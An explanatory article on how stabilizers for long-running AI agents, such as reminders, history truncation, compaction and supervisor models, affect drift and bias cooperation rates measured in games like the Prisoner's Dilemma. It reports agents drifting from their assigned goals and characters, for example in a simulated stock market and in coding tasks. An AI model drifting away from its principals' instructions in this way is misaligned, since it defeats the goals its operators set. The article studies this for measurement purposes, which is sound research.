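# Stabilizing interventions for long-running AI agents and how they bias measurements of cooperation

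## What are stabilizing interventions, and what is a cooperation measurement?

A stabilizing intervention, or stabilizer, is anything that engineers or researchers add to a long run of an AI agent to keep it coherent or following its instructions. It may be a reminder of the original instructions, a summary that replaces a long history, or a second model that steps in when the first makes mistakes. People add stabilizers because agents tend to drift off task over hundreds of steps. Some researchers also study how agents treat one another, especially whether they cooperate when they could profit by not doing so. They measure cooperation by having agents play simple games and counting the cooperative choices. A stabilizer can change those choices too, so a high count may be due as much to the stabilizer as to the model.

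### Agents, scaffolds and context windows

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software runs it in a loop, so that it can act, observe the result and act again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) similarly defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The surrounding software, called the scaffold or, in some sources, the "harness", supplies the prompts, carries out the model's tool calls, and feeds the results back. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together, which matters a good deal once the scaffold contains stabilizers.

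The context window is all the text the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Normally, the scaffold resends the whole history at every turn, from the system prompt (the standing instructions) to the newest message. Each reply is added to the history, so the text grows every turn. Its length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. All four current Claude models in Anthropic's *Models overview* have windows of a million tokens.

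A bigger context window does not remove the problem, because models recall text less accurately as it gets longer, an effect engineers call context rot. An agent may therefore use its history less effectively well before it reaches the hard limit (He, 2026, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*).

### Drift, and one experiment that measured it

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behavior away from its instructions, its goal or its assigned character. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated stock market. The agent managed a portfolio for a fictional firm, and its system prompt gave it one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Each step was one trading quarter. The researchers sorted the stocks so that profitable ones had high emissions and clean ones had low profits. Every purchase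 therefore favored either profit or lower emissions at the expense of the other.

The researchers pushed the agents off course in two ways. In some runs, over 30 steps, the agent received news articles and stakeholder emails favoring the other goal, but no direct order to change. In other runs, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit first, as a means, and to return to cutting emissions once it had met a set condition, such as a certain fund size. The agent had to notice for itself when it had met the condition. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, and the researchers then scored the next 10 steps. The longest profit phases averaged about 91,000 tokens, and the longest runs passed 100,000.

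The main score compares each run with a baseline run, in which the same agent starts with no holdings and faces no pressure:

drift through action = (share of budget put into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline) − (the same share in the test run)

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Negative values count as zero. In runs where the goal changes, a second score measures drift through inaction, based on how much of the final portfolio is still in stocks the agent should have sold, relative to the baseline.

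All four models drifted in some setting. When the prompt just stated a profit goal, scores under pressure ended between 0.51 and 0.93; with an emissions goal, they ended between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only", cut drift significantly for every model, but it was not enough to prevent drift when the goal changed partway through a run. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a 16-step profit phase, even without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 such runs, and the paper describes its adherence as nearly perfect. That is a little generous, since its inaction score reached 0.72 in the hardest setting, meaning it kept most of the wrong stocks it already held.

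Arike and colleagues tested whether longer runs drifted more because the instructions ended up too far back in the text. They replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, a single repeated token, and drift mostly fell well below its earlier level. When they instead replaced the agent's own past turns with random strings, drift rose with the number of such turns. This points to the agent imitating its past behavior, but the researchers call the result only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. In a more persuasive test, they emptied the context window at the end of the profit phase, keeping the system prompt and the portfolio, and longer phases no longer tended to produce more drift.

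Emptying the context window is a drastic stabilizer. The experiment also used a milder one throughout, repeatedly reminding the agents to invest most of their budget. So the agents were not entirely without support, even in a study of drift.

The four models date from 2024, and later ones do better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran newer models in the same market, with a more explicit prompt, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while others seemed to identify the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the variations. This fits the imitation account and means a model can look stable until its history contains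 bad behavior.

The results for coding agents were less reassuring. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve programming tasks and a standing rule, and planted comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule favored speed over repeated security checks, GPT-5 mini followed it at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule was reversed, it drifted little. The agent drifted from its instructions toward safer code, so drift is not always a change for the worse. Neither 2026 study covers the models on sale late in the year, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, so neither shows how far those models drift over runs of several hundred thousand tokens.

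### The five stabilizers

Re-injection means inserting the original instructions, or a short reminder of them, again during the run so that this text is close to the model's next decision.

Truncation removes older history so that the agent sees only the most recent part, called the history window. In a repeated game, this might be the last ten rounds. Anthropic notes that some chat interfaces also truncate history on a "first in, first out" basis.

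Compaction replaces the agent's history with a summary, usually when the context window is nearly full. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary itself, then continues from that summary and the five files it used most recently.

In activation steering, researchers shift a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, in a direction that strengthens or weakens a trait. Activation capping is a version that acts only when the activations leave a chosen range.

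A supervisor agent is a second model that watches the first and corrects, advises or overrules it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this is hard because drift builds up from steps that each look plausible. An earlier supervisor dealt mainly with obvious errors and repeated actions. The 2026 paper describes a supervisor trained to detect and correct drift, which it calls a "steering agent", though this is not a form of activation steering.

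### How researchers count cooperation

The games come from the study of social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. These are the payoffs from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s, with player A's payoff first:

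| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| A defects | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |

A earns more by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

When a game is repeated, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other player's earlier ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains, and a player who defects now may lose more in later rounds than it gains. Tit-for-tat, the program that won both of Axelrod's tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A strategy like this needs to remember only one round, but it does need that memory, so anything that edits an agent's history may also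 change which strategies the agent can use.

This research also often uses two other games. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, which grows and is then split equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. In a trust game, one player can give money to a second, who receives a larger sum than the first player gave and decides how much to give back.

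The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in a run that are cooperative. Two agents that play 500 rounds make 1,000 decisions, so if 700 of them are cooperative, the rate is 70%. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for games of up to 500 rounds between copies of the same model, with history windows from 0 to 80 rounds. It also tracks behavior from early rounds to late ones, which is useful because the overall rate doesn't show drift. A pair that cooperates for 250 rounds and then defects for 250 has drifted, but its rate is 50%, the same as that of a pair that alternates between cooperating and defecting throughout.

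### From an effect to a bias

Let C(m, e, s) be the cooperation rate of model m in environment e with stabilizer s, averaged over repeated runs because results vary somewhat between runs of the same setup. The environment includes the game, the payoffs, the other players and the opening instructions. For instance, Liu and colleagues instruct their agents to aim for long-term total reward, to discourage short-sighted defection. That instruction is part of e when it is given at the start, but if the scaffold inserts it again every fifty rounds to keep the agent on course, the repetitions are part of s.

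The stabilizer effect is the difference that the stabilizer makes, with the model and the environment held fixed:

stabilizer effect = C(m, e, s) − C(m, e, none)

Suppose a model cooperates in 60% of its decisions when it plays unassisted and in 85% when it gets regular reminders. The effect of the reminders is then +25 percentage points. Such an effect can also be negative, and it may differ between models or games.

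The second term is not always available. Once the history outgrows the context window, Anthropic's interface rejects the request with an error, and someone has to shorten the text before the run can continue. The longest profit phases in the stock market experiment used about 1,400 tokens a step, and at that rate a million-token window fills after roughly 700 steps. Beyond that point, no run can continue without a stabilizer, so a researcher can only compare one stabilizer with another or use shorter runs.

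An effect is also not yet a bias. Bias is the gap between what a study measures and what it set out to measure, so it depends on a stated target:

bias = C(m, e, s) − target

If the target is the unassisted model's cooperation rate, C(m, e, none), the study with reminders overstates it by 25 points. (Whether the unassisted model is the best guide to a model's disposition, its tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, is disputed.) If the target is the cooperation rate of a product that will ship with the same reminders, 85% is the right number, and the unassisted test understates it by 25 points. If the company instead ships the model with compaction, and its cooperation rate there is 50%, the study with reminders overstates cooperation by 35 points, even though the effect of the reminders is still 25 points.

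## What does repeating an agent's instructions change?

Re-injection is the simplest of the five stabilizers because the scaffold only has to paste text into the conversation again. Engineers use it because instructions given only at the start seem to influence the agent less as the conversation grows, and because a summary that replaces the history may omit them. In experiments, reminders slow drift. How much they help depends on what they contain and how soon afterwards the behavior is measured, and both factors matter when the behavior is cooperation.

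### Attention decay and two early remedies

The usual explanation for drift involves attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh earlier text. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. As a conversation adds thousands of tokens, a 100-token system prompt may therefore receive a smaller share of the weight. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this attention decay and proposes it as a cause of drift.

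The researchers first measured the drift. Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French. For each round, the researchers then replaced the partner's message with a test question and used a short program to score the new answer from 0 to 1, for instance by how likely it was to be French. Over 200 conversations, the average score fell significantly within the eight rounds. The agents also began to follow their partners' instructions, which they could only pick up from the partners' messages.

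Li and colleagues measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, by adding up the weights on all the tokens of the system prompt, a share they call π(t). A model has many attention "heads", each with its own set of weights. In the head they plotted, π(t) stayed almost level while the agent wrote a reply, then dropped sharply after the other speaker's turn. This differs from simple dilution, where the model would spread its attention evenly and the share would fall with every new token, whoever wrote it.

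Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows decay and drift happening together but doesn't show that one causes the other. The filler runs by Arike and colleagues are also some evidence against distance from the instructions as the main cause, since drift mostly fell even though the instructions were just as far back.

One of the early remedies was system prompt repetition, in which the scaffold inserts the system prompt again before each user message with probability p. At p = 1 the agent sees it every time. The other, split-softmax, leaves the text alone and changes the attention directly:

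new share = π(t)^k, with k between 0 and 1

The method then scales down all the other weights so that the total is still 1. Setting the exponent k to 1 changes nothing, and because π(t) is below 1, a smaller k gives a larger share. For example, if the system prompt has 4% of the attention, k = 0.5 raises its share to 20%.

Both remedies reduced drift, but split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better late. The more strongly Li and colleagues applied either one, the worse the model did on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, inserted partway through a conversation. A stabilizer can therefore change behavior unrelated to the instruction it protects. The success of split-softmax suggests that a model follows its prompt more closely when it attends more to the prompt, but something else could still have caused the drift.

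### A larger test on newer models

The models in that work date from 2023. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of reminder on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with strong or moderate symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) who tells a friend, played by another model, about the school day. The 1,200 conversations each had 28 turns, 14 of them by the student.

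Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's latest replies on 18 symptoms from an established questionnaire for adult ADHD. They scored each symptom from 0 to 3, so the total ranges from 0 to 54. A falling score means the student is showing less of its assigned character.

The scaffold did not intervene in 200 of the conversations, and used one of five interventions in the rest. In four of them, it either repeated the full description of the character or gave a two-sentence reminder to stick to it, on a fixed schedule (after turns 8, 16 and 24) or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. In the fifth, a separate model acting as a monitor wrote a new instruction about the particular symptoms that had drifted whenever the score had moved that far.

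| Intervention | Average score at turn 4 | Average score at turn 28 | Reduction in the rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, triggered by drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, triggered by drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Monitor's instruction, triggered by drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

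Without intervention, the students lost almost three quarters of their score. Every intervention slowed the decline without stopping it. Intervening only after signs of drift worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. Repeating the full description worked modestly better than giving the short reminder, which had no clear effect on students with moderate symptoms.

The 87% figure covers only the decline after turn 8, when the interventions could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, students with a monitor lost 7.7 points and students without any intervention lost 19.9, so the decline was about 60% smaller with a monitor.

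The scores also depend on when the judges rated the agent. The scaffold showed each reminder to the agent for a single reply and then removed it. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.82 points between ratings when the full description appeared between them, and fell by 5.19 points when it did not. With the short reminder, the score fell by 0.55 points when the reminder appeared between ratings and by 4.77 points when it did not. Some of this difference comes from the steep early decline in scores, before any reminder.

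A fairer comparison comes from extra runs in which the scaffold gave a reminder after every rating from turn 8 to turn 24. At the turn 24 rating, the students in these runs had just received a reminder, while those on the original schedule had gone a whole rating period without one. The extra runs scored 4.59 points higher with the full description and 3.43 points higher with the short reminder. At turn 28, when both groups had just had a reminder, the gaps were only 0.33 and 1.25 points. The final scores of 13.2 and 10.9 in the table were therefore measured at a favorable moment, just after a reminder.

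The same thing could happen with cooperation. Suppose a scaffold reminds an agent every 50 rounds, and the agent cooperates 80% of the time in the 10 rounds after each reminder and 50% of the time in the other 40. Its overall cooperation rate is 56%, but a researcher who samples only the rounds just after a reminder will report 80%, and one who samples only the rounds just before will report 50%.

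The monitor's success may come partly from coaching the student on the symptoms the judges rated, as Leins and colleagues acknowledge. The monitor received the current and target scores for the same 18 symptoms and wrote its instruction to close the gaps. The targets were also the student's own scores at turn 4, so if a student started out too mild, the monitor would keep it that way. Similarly, if a monitor in a social dilemma responded to a falling cooperation rate by writing the agent a note to bring it back up, the rate would then largely measure how well the note worked.

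### Does drift level off?

The students without reminders were still losing points at turn 28. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a stable level, or equilibrium, which reminders can lower. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, with zero meaning no difference. They describe the divergence D at each turn like this:

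D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − δ(t)

Here g is the tendency of the divergence to grow or shrink from its current level, and δ is the correction from a reminder. The equilibrium is the level at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes from turn to turn:

change in D = a + b × D, so equilibrium = −a/b

For Llama-3.1-8B without reminders, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives an equilibrium of about 20.4, compared with 17.6 with reminders. For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimate rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper describes the downward shift as consistent. In simulated customer service conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% in all three models tested.

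The evidence for an equilibrium is thin. A negative b could mean that something pulls the model back when it strays, but it could also come from random variation in the divergence around a constant average. In that case, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be about −1, which is close to several of the fitted values. The runs were also short, at around eight to ten turns, so they show only that drift did not visibly build up over that time.

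Leins and colleagues suggest that their students kept drifting because a friend who asks about school never restates the student's symptoms, whereas the other party in a task such as customer service keeps bringing up the goal. A repeated game falls in between, since each round brings up the choice again but not necessarily the goal or the assigned character. If the drift of an agent without reminders levels off, the stabilizer effect should level off too. If the agent keeps drifting, the effect will grow with the length of the run, and a measurement from 50 rounds will poorly predict the effect at 500.

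### Three reminders in a social dilemma

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for hundreds of rounds, and the scaffold adds a reminder before each decision. The reminder could restate the rules, the goal of maximizing payoff, or a friendly character assigned at the start. All three are re-injection, but some could raise cooperation and others lower it. No published experiment appears to have compared their effects on cooperation rates, so the predictions here are inferences, partly supported by related experiments.

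Repeating the rules can change how much agents cooperate, depending on the wording. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) includes a public goods game for ten agents, in which each contributed token returns half a token to its owner and five tokens to the group as a whole. The agents also read in the rules that the group earns more when contributions are high, and that they should consider how this round's choice affects later ones. This is all accurate, but a scaffold that repeats it before every round also repeats an argument for contributing. Repeating instead that each contributed token leaves its owner half a token worse off would be just as accurate and would probably lower contributions.

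The effect of a payoff reminder should depend on the period it refers to. Take Axelrod's payoffs and an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. If q is the chance of another round after each one, the expected totals are:

always cooperate: 3/(1 − q)

always defect: 5 + q/(1 − q)

Cooperation earns more whenever q is above 0.5. Liu and colleagues tell their agents that the chance of another round is very high, for example 99%, at which cooperating earns an average of 300 points and defecting earns 104. An agent that follows a reminder to maximize its long-run payoff should cooperate with this opponent. An agent reminded only to maximize its payoff may consider just the current round, in which defecting always earns more. Liu and colleagues restate the rules and the long-run goal in every round's prompt, so their cooperation rates already include whatever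 effect this repetition has.

Reminding an agent of its friendly character should make it cooperate more, but how much more may depend on how the character is described. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) counts the format of that description among the small changes under which a claim about cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma should still hold.

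The closest experiment to the comparison above is in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026). Three agents played five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or one of two related games, chatting briefly before each decision. The agent being studied had a system prompt that began "You are a competitive game player" and otherwise contained only requests to read the instructions and use the right format. One opponent was told to value the others' well-being, and the other to win by any means.

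In some games, the scaffold repeated the system prompt before every response. In others, it also added statements that the model had tended to agree with before the game, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." The researchers gave the agent yes-or-no personality questions before and after play. This table shows the change in agreeableness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

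| Model | No reminder | System prompt repeated | System prompt and statements repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.32 | −0.46 | −0.06 |

Repeating the system prompt made three of the four models less agreeable, and the added statements mostly reversed this. Antisocial traits such as Machiavellianism followed a similar pattern in those models. Chang and colleagues explain that the system prompt leaves out the model's own kinder tendencies, so repeating it does nothing to preserve them. A simpler explanation may be that the repeated text calls the agent competitive. The agents also had little time to drift from their instructions, since the average history at the end of a game was under 1,900 tokens for every model. The reminders probably added emphasis more than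 they corrected drift.

These are answers to questions, however, and the paper does not report how the reminders changed the agents' cooperation rates. As with Leins and colleagues' monitor, the intervention also contains part of the test. The added statements came from the same collection as the questions, and an agent that has just read that it believes in kindness will tend to agree with similar statements.

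A reminder can go further and name the measured behavior itself. One example comes from GovSim, a simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024). Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. The main measure is how many of the 12 months the stock survives.

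In one version, the researchers added a line to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated sustainable amount. Survival rose by four months on average, excluding two cases already at the maximum. The line was meant to encourage moral reasoning, not to counter drift. But the agents see it each time they decide how much to catch, so it works like a reminder, and it refers directly to the overfishing that the survival measure is meant to detect.

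*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with three to five runs per setup and also found that the effect varied widely between models. Adding the line raised GPT-4o-mini's survival from 1 month to 12, but Llama-2-7B's stayed at 1 month. DeepSeek-V3 already lasted all 12 months without the line, so adding it could not increase its survival.

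GPT-4o also survived 12 months with or without the line, but the average catch per agent over the whole run rose from 71 tons to 116 with it, close to the sustainable maximum of 120. The agents had been fishing too little and took more when they saw the safe limit, whereas the line had made other models hold back. Survival figures alone would not show this difference. *Theory of Scene* (2026) ran GovSim without this line and without the usual discussion between agents, so each agent had to work out a sustainable catch for itself.

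## How does cutting off older history change cooperation?

Truncation removes the oldest part of an agent's history and, unlike a summary, leaves no trace of it. In a repeated game, that history records who cooperated and who defected, so a shorter window changes the evidence an agent uses to choose its next move. In the largest experiment on this, shortening the window from 80 rounds to 2 raised one model's cooperation rate by 85 points in one game and did not change that model's rate in another. In an older experiment with a different kind of opponent, a short window lowered cooperation.

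### The same rule with two windows

Suppose an agent follows one simple rule. It defects whenever it can see a defection by its partner in the last k rounds, and otherwise it cooperates. The partner tries to cooperate every time but makes a mistake once every 100 rounds. Each mistake stays visible for k rounds, so the agent defects k times in every 100:

agent's cooperation rate = 1 − k/100, for k up to 100

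The agent cooperates in 98% of its decisions with k = 2 and in 20% with k = 80. Although it follows the same rule in both versions, a researcher would call it forgiving after running only the first and vindictive after running only the second. With no truncation, the agent would never cooperate again after the first mistake.

A simulation in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) shows the same pattern with rule-based players that give graded responses. One player cut its contribution for one round, then returned to normal. Full cooperation returned within three rounds when the memory window was one round, but had only partly returned after ten rounds when the window was ten.

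The partner in the worked example never retaliates, but researchers often have copies of the same model play each other. If both players follow the rule and the window is at least two rounds, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. One agent defects in response to the mistake, the other defects in response to that, and from then on each always has a recent defection to respond to. To recover, both would have to overlook visible defections for k rounds in a row, until the last one drops out of the window. If each agent overlooks a visible defection half the time, the chance that a given attempt succeeds is 0.5^(2k), which is 1 in 16 for a window of two and practically zero for a window of 80. A short window can therefore help cooperation survive, because the agents have to overlook defections for fewer rounds.

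### Seven models, four games and nine windows

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging in size from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B. Copies of each model played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which both players choose at the same time, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each of two players claims between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the player who claimed less gains 2 points and the other loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

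The agents saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran each combination three times. The history listed each round's moves and payoff in one short line. Agents wrote brief reasoning before each choice, but later prompts did not include it.

The prompt restates the rules and the goal every round, so truncation never removed the instructions, and losing them can't explain differences between windows. But because all nine conditions include this repetition, the results may not carry over to a scaffold that states the goal only once, at the start.

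There was also no condition without truncation. After round 80, even the agents with the longest window lost old rounds, so comparing the 2-round and 80-round windows means comparing two stabilizing interventions.

This table shows the cooperation rate, in percent, for some of the 28 combinations of model and game:

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
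| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 36.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods game | 8.2 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
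| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

In ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90% for every history window of two or more rounds. In the other 18, it was lower with an 80-round window than with a two-round window, a decline that Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. They describe the decline as severe in all 18. It exceeded 20 percentage points in 15 of them, but "severe" is too strong for Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell by only 3 points.

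Window length can also change which model cooperates more. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated far more than Mistral-7B when both had a window of two rounds, but far less when both had a window of 80.

Cooperation often doesn't change steadily as the window gets longer. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the Traveler's Dilemma with a window of 10, but with a window of 20 it averaged 67%, with a standard deviation of 43 points across three runs. Some runs stayed cooperative and others collapsed, so the average is a poor guide to what the next run will do. Results can also change sharply between very short windows. Gemma-3-12B never contributed in the public goods game with a window of one round, but contributed 74% of the time with a window of two.

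The steady cooperation rates of 100% are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. If two copies of Llama-3.3-70B cooperate in every round, a longer window only adds more cooperation to the history they see, so these runs don't show what the model would do after a defection. In the trust game, where defections did occur, the model's cooperation rate fell to 6.9%. The model is therefore not resistant to long histories in general, and Liu and colleagues also conclude that its protection depends on the game.

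### Length or content

A longer window adds text to the prompt as well as evidence about the partner, and models often handle long prompts less well. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds on display in the trust game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Only the most recent rounds were real. The table sets some of the results beside those for an ordinary two-round window:

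| Model | 2 real rounds only | 2 real, 78 invented | 10 real, 70 invented | 80 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 84.0 | 46.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 36.3 | 26.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 97.4 | 65.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 87.9 | 70.8 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 45.4 | 32.7 | 34.8 |

Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 2% of the time when shown 80 real rounds and 88% of the time when 78 of the 80 were invented, so the length of the history alone cannot explain the difference. All five models also cooperated more with the 78 invented rounds than with a plain two-round window, so replacing the older defections with a record of cooperation had a larger effect than only removing them.

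A variant in the Traveler's Dilemma supports the same conclusion. Its invented history mixed rounds of the highest claims with rounds of the lowest, in roughly the proportions of actual play, instead of using only cooperative rounds. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate was 42% after the purely cooperative history and 3% after the mixed one. Mistral-7B's rates were 52% and 29%, respectively.

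These results don't explain why the content matters. An agent that reads roughly 78 rounds of mutual cooperation may infer that its partner is trustworthy, or it may just continue the pattern in the text. The agents in the stock market experiment by Arike and colleagues seemed to do the latter, imitating their own past trades. Both explanations fit the results here because both players cooperated in every invented round. A history in which only the partner had cooperated would help to distinguish trust from imitation.

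### Pairing short memories with long ones

When copies of a model play each other, changing the history window changes it for both players. An agent with a long window may defect because of how it interprets the history, or because its partner, also with a long window, has become hostile. The stabilizer effect should be measured with the other players held fixed, but this design changes them too.

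Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw 2 rounds of history with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the short-window agent cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Gemma-3-12B, the short-window agent cooperated 38% of the time and the long-window agent 18%. The rate was 51% when both agents had short windows and 9.5% when both had long ones, so each agent's behavior depended on both its own window and its partner's.

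Part of that gap may come from the roles. The payoffs in this trust game differ between the two players, and the results list the short-window agent as Player 1 every time. The public goods game avoids the problem because all three players have the same payoffs. There, one short-window agent played with two long-window agents:

| Model | Short-window agent | Two long-window agents |
|---|---|---|
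| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.7 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 48.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.9 | 58.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The gap is large for two models and small or absent for the other three. A single long-memory player does not lower cooperation with every model, although Liu and colleagues write that even one spreads distrust through the group. Groups of Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 83% of the time when all three players had short windows, 89% when one had a long window and 90% when two did. The average dropped only when all three had long windows, to 46%, and those runs varied widely.

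So if a study truncates only one agent's history, that agent's partners may also cooperate at different rates, even though their own scaffolds have not changed.

### Does written reasoning make it worse?

In another version of the experiment, agents were prompted to give only their choice, with no explanation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 100% in the trust game with an 80-round window, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's rose from 8% to 85% in the Traveler's Dilemma. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning amplifies the curse because agents that write out their thinking tend to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

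They chose those examples by taking, for each model, the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation the most. Across all 28 combinations with an 80-round window, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17, the same in 7 and lower in 4. Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time in the public goods game when it reasoned and never when it didn't. Without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game still fell from 91% with a two-round window to 2% with an 80-round window. However, the GPT-OSS models normally reason before they answer and may have done so here despite being told not to.

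In the public goods game, the three-round results without reasoning look wrong. Gemma-3-12B's contribution rate was 79% with a three-round window and 0% with every other window. Several other models show a similar jump at three rounds, to about their rate with reasoning. Perhaps those runs used the wrong prompt. The results for the other windows don't depend on them.

The researchers also compared how often the written reasoning used forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", and terms about risk and past patterns. At 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the matches in the ten stable combinations and 34% in the other 18. This is weak evidence that forward-looking thought keeps cooperation going, because the forward-looking list includes phrases such as "maintain cooperation" and "both receive". An agent will write these more often when its game is going well.

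To test the idea more directly, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. They used 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, selected for forward-looking language and not for the choice that followed. The effect at 80 rounds was large:

| Game | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 |
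| Public goods game | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 |

The improvement also appeared in three games that were not in the training examples. The Traveler's Dilemma is the most informative of these because its cooperative move has a different label from the one in the public goods game, so the model had not just learned to repeat a label. The improvement was also least reliable in this game, where between an eighth and a quarter of the runs collapsed into low claims at some window sizes.

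The experiment shows that a little training can change how a model responds to long histories, but it is less clear that forward-looking reasoning caused the change. As the researchers point out, about 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral-7B may have learned to cooperate in general and to use the language that usually accompanies cooperation. Training another copy on equally cooperative examples without the forward-looking language would help show whether the forward-looking reasoning mattered.

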